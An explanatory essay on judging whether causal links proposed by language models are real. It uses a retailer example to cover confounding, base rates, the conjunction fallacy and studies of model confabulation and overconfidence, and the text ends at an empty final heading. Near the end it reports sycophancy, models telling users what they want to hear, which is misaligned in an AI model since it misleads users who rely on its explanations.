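# Telling genuine causal insight from persuasive but spurious links in AI model reasoning

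## What makes a proposed causal link real, spurious or confabulated

People ask large language models such as Claude and ChatGPT to explain causes as well as state facts. They ask why a product failed, what brings on a disease or what decided an election. A model can usually propose a cause and a mechanism within seconds. Some of these causes are real ones that specialists had overlooked, and others are coincidences with a persuasive explanation. Statisticians, psychologists and philosophers were working on how to tell the two apart long before language models existed, but a user can now collect twenty plausible causes in an afternoon.

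Suppose an investor follows forty listed retailers and asks a model what everyone else has missed about them. The model answers that paying suppliers late lowers sales a year later, because suppliers waiting to be paid hold back stock. The investor checks the accounts and finds that retailers that paid late in one year tended to sell less in the next.

The investor's figures could have come from any of five sources. Course slides from the University of California, San Francisco list the possible sources of a statistical association: random fluctuation, the first thing causing the second, the second causing the first, a common cause of both, and a selection of cases that depends on a common effect of both. According to the slides, the usual goal of an analysis is to eliminate four of the five.

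Chance is the simplest source of a spurious link. Forty companies is a small sample, and a set of accounts yields dozens of ratios. Anyone who compares enough of these ratios with the following year's sales will find one that fits, and the fit will probably disappear a year later.

Reverse causation is possible here, because a slump can continue from one year into the next. A retailer whose sales begin to fall in spring is short of cash by autumn, pays its suppliers late, and keeps losing sales the next year. The falling sales caused the late payment, but the late payment appears first in the annual figures.

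Weak demand may instead cause both the late payments and the lower sales. Customers in some regions have less to spend, so the retailers there run short of cash and pay late now, and they sell less next year. Statisticians call such a third factor a confounder. If it accounts for the whole pattern, late payment does not reduce sales.

The choice of companies can also create the pattern. Suppose the investor built the list from retailers that the business press had written about over those two years. Reporters cover a retailer when its suppliers complain of unpaid bills or when its sales leap. The prompt payers on the list are then mostly there because their sales leapt, while the late payers are there because of their unpaid bills and have ordinary sales. Late payment is therefore associated with lower sales on the list, even if the two are unrelated among retailers in general. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz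 and Robins, in *Epidemiology*, distinguish this selection bias, which comes from conditioning on a common effect (here, press coverage), from confounding, which comes from a common cause.

The remedy depends on this distinction. Comparing only retailers that faced similar demand addresses confounding by weak demand, but adjusting for every available variable can increase bias. Hernán's page at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study of birth defects in which blind adjustment for confounding could leave more bias than no adjustment. In the model's explanation, late payment does its damage through emptier shelves, so an investor who compared only retailers with equally full shelves would remove that effect from the comparison.

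To propose a causal link is to claim that changing one thing would change another. The link is spurious if that claim is false, even if the two things do occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". Social scientists and statisticians like these theories, but philosophers have found many difficulties in them. The idea of manipulation is useful for judging a proposed link because it makes the claim definite: if these retailers paid sooner, their sales would hold up better.

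The link need not hold for every company. UCSF's slides sort individuals into four types, which also apply to retailers. "Doomed" retailers would see sales fall whether they paid late or on time, and "immune" ones would not see a fall either way. "Causative" retailers would see a fall only if they paid late. "Protective" ones would see a fall only if they paid on time, perhaps because paying late would leave them cash for advertising. Late payment makes falling sales more common if causative retailers outnumber protective ones. Nobody can sort the actual forty this way, because each retailer either paid late or did not, and nobody can observe what its sales would have been otherwise.

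An insight is a causal link that is true, not already obvious and supported by evidence. The investor wants one for its edge, meaning the advantage a user hopes to gain from a link that others have missed. If every trade creditor already knows that unpaid suppliers ship less, that link may be true but gives no edge. A spurious link can still work for a while as a warning sign. Late payment will keep predicting poor sales as long as weak demand makes retailers pay late, but a finance director would not raise sales by paying suppliers sooner.

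### The link and the reason given for it

The model also gave a reason for the link, "because suppliers hold back stock", which readers can easily take as two claims. The first is about retailers, and it may be false even if late payment does lower sales, since suppliers might deliver as before and charge more. The second is that this reasoning led the model to the link. Whether the link is true is a separate question from whether the stated reason is how the model reached it. The model could have picked up a true link from a trade magazine in its training text and come up with the explanation about stock afterwards, or it could have reasoned just as it wrote, but from a false premise.

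*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) similarly distinguishes between a model predicting a human choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and identifying what produced it. Accurate prediction followed by a persuasive rationale can look like explanation, so Wang would credit a model only with the strongest claim that the evidence supports. By that rule, the investor's model should be credited with a hypothesis.

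A confabulation is a plausible explanation that someone gives without knowing the real cause and without intending to deceive. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, takes the word from neuropsychology, where it describes patients with certain brain lesions who give coherent, confident but false reasons for their own behaviour and believe them.

Healthy people do something similar. In one study reported in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later answered questions such as naming a detergent.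 Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of target words, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs well, but said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it.

In one of the studies, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched a teacher with a European accent behave either warmly or coldly. The coldness made students rate the teacher's looks, mannerisms and accent as irritating, but they insisted that these traits had made them dislike the teacher.

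Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked for a reason rely on a general theory of what would plausibly influence anyone, rather than a memory of what influenced them. The best support for this comes from an experiment in which 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with one or two descriptive passages missing from some copies. The passages made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet readers who had seen the passages said that these had increased the impact, and readers who had not seen them predicted almost exactly the same increase. Because both groups gave the same wrong answer, it probably did not come from the experience of reading the passages. The psychologists' own predictions about which influences would matter were no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

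This evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies cannot show that people are never accurate. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused a decision, when the proper object of introspection is the process of deciding. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it does little to help a user who wants to know about causes.

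Chacón Sartori finds a structural counterpart to confabulation in language models, which respond to a request for an explanation with statistically probable text whether or not they have any access to the causes. In one experiment, a model (an earlier Claude, Opus 4.5, in the published case) chose settings for a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. Its changes made the code run faster 72% of the time, but its stated reason matched the measurements only 41% of the time. For one program, the model attributed a gain of about 1% to fewer cache misses (trips to slower memory), but the miss rate stayed at about 22.17% throughout. In a second task, the model tuned the training of a neural network and could see the relevant quantities directly. Its explanations matched 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time.

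Two tasks are not much to generalise from, and Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the scoring of explanations could be off by 10 to 15 points. Still, the retailers' case looks more like the compiler case, because their accounts record payments and sales but not the deliveries that a supplier decided not to make.

Such results are unsurprising given how developers train these models. In the first stage, the model predicts each next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each attempt, developers adjust the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation a little more probable. A model that predicts well has absorbed a great deal about the world, including which causes people usually give for which effects. In the second stage, the model writes whole answers, which people, other models or automatic tests grade, and developers adjust the numbers to make answers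 like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grades follow the truth fairly closely when the task is a sum with a known result or a program that has to run. For a question about retailers, a grader can mostly judge whether the answer reads well and fits what is already known, and nobody at either stage checks whether suppliers actually held back stock.

### Where a computer can check the answer

A reliable check can show that a mathematical proof is correct even without an explanation that humans can read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer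 can verify step by step, and came with no human-readable paper. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities stated in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. Experts had already vetted the formal wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis in that exact wording, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

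None of this required a reliable author, or a reader who found the proof convincing or could even follow it. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) assume that language models are unreliable at mathematics, and have them write proofs for Lean to accept or reject. Their best agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Its failures on the other 344 cost money but did not mislead anyone.

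Even when a proof is checked in Lean, people have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI published about 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

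No program can verify the claim about suppliers. There is no agreed set of axioms for how wholesalers treat a slow payer, "late" and "lower" are vague until someone defines them, and no record exists of the sales a late payer would have had if it had paid on time. Medicine comes closest to such a check with randomized trials, though a trial gives an estimate with a margin of error, for the kind of patient who took part. An investor cannot order twenty retailers to stop paying their bills, and a political scientist cannot rerun an election. A computer can check the arithmetic in an analysis of such cases, but not the causal conclusion.

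### Changing the odds

What remains is to hold the claim with some degree of confidence and to change that degree as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Write H for the claim and E for a piece of evidence. The probability of H once E is known equals P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E), and the same formula holds for "not H". Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves a short rule:

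new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If a piece of evidence appears for 60% of true claims of that kind and 20% of false ones, the ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but by its full ratio only if it is independent of the first. For example, a second paragraph from the same model that only rewords the first has a ratio close to 1.

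The rule also shows why the investor's discovery in the accounts was such weak evidence. Late payers should sell less the next year whether late payment lowers sales or weak demand causes both, and the accounts show that they did. The likelihood ratio between those two explanations is therefore about 1, so the figures don't change the odds between them, though they do count against the idea that payment and sales are unrelated. Stock records would help more, because suppliers who hold back goods leave shelves empty before sales fall, whereas weak demand leaves shelves full of unsold goods.

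## Starting from how often such proposals prove true

The odds rule needs starting odds, and the 20% in the worked example was only an illustration. A better figure comes from the base rate, which is how often claims of this kind turn out true, before anyone considers the details of this one. People tend to give the base rate too little weight once they have a vivid description, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

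Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated base-rate neglect in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). Their participants all read the same short personality sketches of men from a group of 100 professionals and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. Some had heard that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the others had heard the reverse.

Both groups read the same sketches, so their answers should have differed only because of the base rates. By Bayes' rule, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains, the odds on "engineer" should be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high for the group told "70 engineers". If a sketch led the other group to answer 50%, this group should have answered 84%. It actually averaged about 55%, and the other group about 50%. Participants given no sketch correctly answered 70% or 30%. But a sketch that revealed nothing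 about the man's profession (he was 30, married, able and popular with his colleagues) moved both groups to 50%.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance. In another of their experiments, graduate students ranked nine fields of study by how likely a student called Tom W. was to be in each. The ranking correlated at 0.97 with how closely Tom resembled a typical student of the field, and at −0.65 with how many students people thought the field had.

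The taxi problem, which the two psychologists also devised, gives numbers for both kinds of information. In a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a taxi hits someone at night and drives off. A witness says the taxi was blue. When the court tests him in similar light, he correctly identifies each colour 80% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue?

The probability that the taxi was blue is 41%, though the most common answer is 80%. The starting odds on blue are 15 to 85. The witness says "blue" for 80% of blue taxis and 20% of green ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 60 to 85, or a probability of 60/145. The taxi was still more likely green, because green taxis are so common that the witness's mistakes about them would outnumber his correct identifications of blue ones.

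### Base rates that fit a story

Tversky and Kahneman later changed one detail, so that the two companies run equally many taxis but green taxis are involved in 85% of the city's accidents. The correct answer is still 41%. The typical answer fell from 80% to about 60%, so people were using the base rate, though still not enough. A high share of accidents suggests that the green company hires reckless drivers, which would help to explain this accident. In the original version, people ignored the green company's high share of the taxis on the road, which doesn't help to explain the accident.

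This is a problem for anyone judging a model's proposal. People ignore facts like "few proposals of this kind hold up" because they have nothing to do with wholesalers or empty shelves. The investor has to weigh a bare percentage against a story about suppliers. It may help to think of the percentage as a fact about the source, as with the reckless drivers. The model that wrote this explanation writes equally fluent ones for links that fail.

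Jonathan Koehler thought psychologists had made too much of base-rate neglect. In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), he argued that people in most experiments do use base rates, but less than Bayes' rule requires, and that how much they use them depends on how the task presents them. He also questioned that standard, because people outside the laboratory aren't given a single correct base rate. The available figures may be old, unreliable or taken from cases unlike the present one, so people may be right to discount them.

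Gerd Gigerenzer objected to the format of these problems. In 1995, he and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that people reason far better with counts of cases than with percentages. Using counts raised the share of correct solutions from 16% to 46%. The taxi problem is nearly easy when stated in counts. Of 100 taxis, 15 are blue, and the witness calls 12 of those blue. The other 85 are green, and he calls 17 of those blue. So he says "blue" 29 times and is right 12 times. According to *CogBias* (2026), a review of such biases in language models, counts reduce base-rate neglect in models too. In earlier work, Gigerenzer and other colleagues also found that people used the base rate much more in the engineer problem when they drew the sketches from an urn themselves and could see that the draw was random.

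Neither criticism changes the 41% answer. If the base rate fits the case, leaving it out gives the wrong answer, and the accident version shows that people underuse it even when they notice it. Gigerenzer's remedy is worth adopting because "about 8 of 280 such proposals held up" is easier to reason with than "3%". Koehler's complaint is harder to deal with because the investor has to find a base rate and defend it.

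Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, points out that anyone judging whether a sign predicts an outcome must also correct for a second base rate, which is how common the sign is. Experiments since about 1980 have found that people rate a common sign as a stronger predictor than a rare one that predicts equally well. Suppose that 24 of the forty retailers had paid late and 18 of those had then sold less. If 12 of the 16 prompt payers had also sold less, the share would be 75% in both groups, and late payment would not predict lower sales despite the 18 confirming cases.

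### The outside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they start from a base rate, which is how often an event happened in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. The inside view starts from the details of the case itself.

In a 2019 tournament, forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September. One forecaster reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The first answer is more interesting to read, but only the second helps to estimate roughly how often such launches happen.

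Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, tested whether people who reason in the second way forecast better. They trained a text classifier on 200 written rationales, half of which used a comparison class (their term for a reference class), then used it to score tens of thousands of others for signs of one. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, so it is only a rough measure. The first study covered 27,507 rationales by 485 online workers. Forecasters who used comparison classes more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. The second study covered 69,263 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015. The correlation there was 0.32, the highest of any feature of the writing that the researchers measured.

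These effects are modest. The squared correlations imply that about 3% of the variation in accuracy was associated with the use of comparison classes in the first study, and about 10% in the second. Length may explain part of this association, because better forecasters wrote longer rationales, which have more room for a comparison class, but comparison classes predicted accuracy better than length did. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to training, which improved their accuracy and slightly increased their use of comparison classes. But the training also taught them to average several sources and avoid overconfidence, so it cannot show that comparison classes caused the improvement. In the final year, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. The ticks correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the comparison classes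 the classifier detected in their rationales.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found causal reasoning in 77% of 55,463 forecasting rationales but statistical reasoning in only 19%. Developers have started instructing AI forecasters to take the outside view. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) instructs a forecasting agent to establish the base rate before considering the specifics, so that a vivid but unrepresentative story does not dominate.

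### What happened to 280 proposals

*Can AI Do Financial Research?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving investors a measured base rate. In the study, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed accounting formulas that might predict which shares would do well. For each of eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment, it made five proposals in each of seven rounds, 280 in all. Each proposal included a predicted direction and a short economic explanation. A fixed program tested the formulas on US shares from 1963 to 2024 and returned the results, which the agent used in the next round.

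The first filter was a conventional significance test. For each month, the program measured how strongly a company's rank on the formula was associated with its share return, and averaged the monthly figures. A formula passed if the average was more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in the predicted direction. Of the 280 proposals, 159 passed. Another 103 were too weak, 8 were significant in the wrong direction and 10 did not run.

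Luck does not explain most of those passes. A worthless formula would pass in the predicted direction about 2.5% of the time, or about 7 times in 280. Even in the first round, before the agent had seen results for any of its own ideas, 44% passed. But passing was not much of an achievement, since 34% of the 99 standard accounting formulas that Liu and colleagues generated without a language model also passed.

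The second filter cut the 159 formulas to 38 by removing repetition. Many were variations on one idea, such as fast growth in a company with heavy debts. The researchers dropped near-duplicates, put the remaining formulas for each pair of themes into a single regression, and removed the weakest one at a time until every formula left added something the others did not.

The strictest filters tested whether those 38 were new. One set of tests checked whether the profits from trading on a formula were already explained by standard models, which account for share returns using a few known factors such as company size, profitability and investment. Between 5 and 8 of the 38 still earned an unexplained return, depending on the model. Another test compared each formula with the ten most similar of 209 published predictors. Nine formulas still added information at the conventional threshold, and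 six did at a much higher one. (Corrections for the number of formulas tried removed fewer, leaving 24 to 30 of the 38.) Liu and colleagues put the final count at about 6 to 9, or 2.1% to 3.2% of the proposals.

That count is a range across separate tests, so fewer formulas may pass all of them. The formula that did best against the published predictors combined debt with growth in plant and equipment, but it had no unexplained return under one of the standard models.

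Every filter tests only how well a formula predicts, so surviving the filters does not prove causation either. The same formula predicts poor returns for indebted companies that are expanding their plant quickly, which the agent attributed to reckless management. But investors may have overpriced those companies' shares, which let the companies raise and spend money cheaply, and the shares then fell as the overpricing was corrected. In that case, overpricing caused both the expansion and the poor returns, and cancelling a new factory would not have spared shareholders the loss.

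The agent also learned from results on the same data that the final tests used, so no unused period was left to check it against. The nearest substitute is the period after 2010, when only 16 of the 38 remained significant.

Failure doesn't prove that a link is false, either. The comparisons with standard models and published predictors eliminated formulas that weren't new, and some of those may reflect real causes that finance professors have known about for decades. The 3% is therefore close to the rate of new and durable predictions. The rate of true causal links could be higher or lower, though the well-known ones would give the investor no edge.

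### Asking the model for the base rate

It would be quicker to ask the model how often such claims hold up. Models are good at using a base rate that somebody gives them. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave older models ten classic questions about beliefs, including one on base-rate neglect. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, while its predecessor did so for only two. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave newer models problems like this one: a condition affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. The chance that someone who tests positive has the condition is 8.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost exactly right on such problems. Two small models did much worse when Jhang wrote the problems as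 prose, with average errors of 11 and 30 percentage points, though that pilot used only four problems.

Models are less reliable when they have to supply the base rate themselves. In *OptimismBench* (2026), all sixteen models repeated a probability correctly when the scenario stated it. When they had to infer one, all sixteen were biased, fourteen towards good outcomes and two towards bad ones. *MoBayes* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, found that GPT-5.4 working alone did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones, and attributes this to the training text, in which some diseases appear far more often than others. If that is right, a model's estimate of how often something happens partly reflects how often people write about it. Business writers describe many clever links that worked and few that failed, so a model may overestimate how often such links hold.

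Models also overrate their own chances of solving a problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its probability of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 9, or about 10%. It did do better on problems it gave higher estimates, solving 3 of the 8 it rated in the 80–89% range and 2 of the 42 it rated in the 50–59% range. The estimates were therefore useful for choosing which problem to try first, but they were much too high to use as a base rate.

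It helps to find out how often such proposals prove true and to include that rate in the prompt, though this is only a partial remedy. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that models judged hypotheses somewhat better after researchers told them to start from 50%, the true share of correct hypotheses in the set, but that further training on such judgements helped much more.

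A model may also object when someone else uses a base rate. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate whether a man or a woman was the pilot on an airline crew, and both models used the fact that most pilots are men. In the same session, the models read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o's typical rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, lower than the 3 or 4 people gave in the original study.

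Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but the doctor example is a poor test of it. In a separate experiment, the models nearly always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery is not a nurse, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors and Person X is wrong. The models were equally harsh in the butcher and firefighter examples, where this defence is weaker. Many people who carve a pig, for instance, are not butchers. Both models are old, and all the tasks concerned gender and jobs. The result is a reason to be careful with claims about groups of people, where a model may reject a sound base rate because it sounds offensive. That is unlikely to happen with a base rate for retailers.

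### Choosing a reference class

Every claim belongs to many classes. The late-payment claim is a proposal by a language model, a claim about retailers, a claim about company accounts and an answer to "what has everyone missed?". The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The class of all causal claims is too broad to be useful. This model's claims about retailers' payments to suppliers would be the ideal class, but nobody has counted how many of them prove true.

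Between those extremes, the class should match the claim on the features that affect how often a claim fails: who proposed it, how many candidates they went through, and what counted as success. The success rate of Chaudhuri and colleagues' agent on the Erdős problems was also close to 3%, but a failed proof attempt is weak evidence about a claim on retail sales. The user should settle on the class before reading the model's explanation, because afterwards it is too easy to place the claim in some small and successful group, such as "links that work through suppliers".

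Published return predictors are an obvious alternative reference class, because other researchers have retested many of them. According to Liu and colleagues, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) retested 452 and found that 65% failed under standard procedures, or 82% after a correction for multiple testing. So 35% held up, or 18% after the correction, and both figures are far higher than 3%.

When two classes disagree like this, the first thing to check is whether they count the same thing, and these do not. A published predictor has already passed review by its authors, a referee and an editor, but nobody has vetted the late-payment claim. Hou and colleagues tested only whether each old result still appeared, whereas the strictest tests of the agent's formulas also required something new. Both differences favour using the lower figure for a new proposal that is supposed to give an edge.

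If the disagreement remains, the user can do the calculation with both figures and see whether the choice matters. The table shows the results for strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Reference class | Starting probability | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model's proposals that passed the strictest tests (Liu and colleagues) | 3% | 24% |
| Model's proposals that added independent information (Liu and colleagues) | 13.6% | 61% |
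| Published predictors that held up after correction (Hou and colleagues) | 18% | 69% |
| Published predictors that held up under standard procedures (Hou and colleagues) | 35% | 84% |

All four rows lead to the same decision for an investor who would act at 20%, so that investor doesn't need to settle which class applies. If the investor would act only above 50%, they have to defend their choice between the first row and the other three.

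The best class in the long run is the user's own record of what the model proposed and how it turned out. This record is short at first, so it makes sense to blend it with the broader rate. One standard method treats the broader rate as a number of imaginary past cases. Suppose the investor treats the 3% rate as 30 cases with 0.9 successes, and has checked ten of the model's earlier proposals, of which two held up. The blended rate is (0.9 + 2) / (30 + 10), or about 7%. The investor chooses 30 by judging how closely the broader class resembles their own cases, and this choice matters less as the record grows.

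The investor has no such record yet, so the late-payment claim starts, for illustration, at the 3% survival rate of the agent's formulas, or odds of about 1 to 32. Nobody has measured the rate for claims about retailers. It could be higher, because a real effect on sales can persist, while traders compete away a pattern in share prices once they know of it. But it could also be lower, because the agent had sixty years of data and seven rounds of feedback, and the investor's model answered a single question with neither.

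The 3% estimate can stand even though the investor has already looked at the accounts, because a glance at forty companies over two years is a much weaker test than the agent's first filter. If the claim had passed that filter, the right comparison would be with the 159 formulas that passed, and the estimate would be 4% to 6% (6 to 9 out of 159).

At odds of 1 to 32, the investor needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 32 just to make the claim as likely as not. The model can still be a useful source of ideas. If the investor collects twenty proposals and each has an independent 3% chance of being true, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. But any true ones will be hard to identify, because all twenty will come with a convincing explanation.

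## How much a convincing explanation should count

The 3% does not reflect how good the model's explanation is, though the explanation caught the investor's attention. The model described a chain of events in which a retailer pays late, its suppliers hold back stock, its shelves empty and its customers go elsewhere. Most readers would find this easier to believe than the bare statement that late payment lowers sales.

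The chain is nevertheless less probable than the bare statement, because late payment could also lower sales in other ways, such as through higher prices from suppliers. If each of the three steps after the late payment had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 51% chance (0.8³), and the bare statement would have at least that.

### Why detail persuades

Two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone. People often judge otherwise when the combination makes a better story. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Its best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller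 who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

Critics have objected that some readers take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". A bet on rolls of a die leaves less room for this misreading. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and students won $25 if the sequence they had chosen turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with a green in front. The longer sequence can never turn up without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the students chose it.

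Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely, and this is closer to what a model does when it supplies a cause. Students read about a Mr. P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by probability. In one group, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. For another group, the killing option added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. The motive excludes killings for other reasons, such as revenge or self-defence, so it can only lower the probability.

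Professional forecasters made the same error. At a forecasting congress in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few high guesses) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

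Each analyst saw only one of the two statements, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate was too low. A model's explanation can also help by drawing attention to a possibility. In that case the investor should raise the probability of the general claim, that late payment lowers sales, and keep the probability of the specific story about stock below it.

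### Imagining an outcome, and the feeling of insight

People also persuade themselves when they explain something. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation*, Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) gave students the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. The students then learned that the researchers had made the event up and had no idea what had become of the patient. They still rated the event they had explained as more likely than other students did. So did students who knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

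Just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the candidate it had imagined winning was more likely to win than the other group did.

Derek Koehler (not the Koehler who criticized base-rate research) reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argues that people have to assume temporarily that a claim is true in order to explain it. While they do, they notice whatever fits the claim, and afterwards they find it hard to return to a neutral view. Explaining the opposite outcome reduces the effect.

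Philip Tetlock found that expertise doesn't protect against this. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might secede. The scenarios covered every possibility and excluded one another, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the exercise the total was well over that. The inflation was greatest among the open-minded experts, who otherwise forecast better than their colleagues, because they could see how almost any scenario might come about. An investor who reads twenty of a model's explanations with an open mind runs a similar risk of finding too many of them likely.

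A good explanation can also produce a sudden feeling that everything fits. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) induced that feeling with anagrams. They asked 300 participants to judge whether statements were true, and some statements contained a scrambled word, such as "ithlium" for "lithium", that participants had to solve first. Solving the anagram provided no evidence for the statement, yet participants gave higher truth ratings to statements whose anagram they had solved, even when the statement was false. The effect was strongest when they reported an "aha" moment.

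Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that feelings of insight usually accompany correct ideas. Most of the evidence for this comes from puzzles, where a wrong solution seldom fits all the clues. But a false story about suppliers can fit everything the investor knows, because the investor knows little about suppliers. Someone who asks what everybody else has missed is also asking for the kind of answer that produces a feeling of insight.

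### Arguments for both sides of the same answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how much a model's arguments sway people when the arguments add no evidence. They took the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" by saying that a bedroom is a private space, and against it by saying that people in many households share one.

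Five people rated each answer in each condition, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows their average ratings over the two sets of questions.

| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Every kind of argument narrowed the gap in plausibility between correct and wrong answers by at least a third, and that gap matters most to anyone trying to tell true claims from false ones. An argument in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible, as expected, but made correct answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers conclude that it is only plausible. Arguments against an answer had larger effects, and lowered ratings of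 correct answers by more than a point. Showing both sides did not restore the original gap.

Asking a second model to judge the explanation may not help. Palta and colleagues repeated the experiment with 17 models, and an argument for a wrong answer raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as it raised people's. The increase was nearly as large for models from other developers as for OpenAI's models, which might have favoured the arguments because GPT-4o wrote them.

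The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may account for part of the change. The models are also old. Still, the raters hardly needed help with these common-sense questions. Most investors know far less about trade credit, so a convincing explanation may sway them more easily.

Expertise affects what a reader finds convincing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that technical terms may convince a layperson of reasoning that a doctor would recognise as flawed. They attribute part of the appeal of models' explanations to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. A wholesaler's credit manager would be a better judge of the late-payment story than the investor or another investor with the same hunch.

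### Four theories for every pattern

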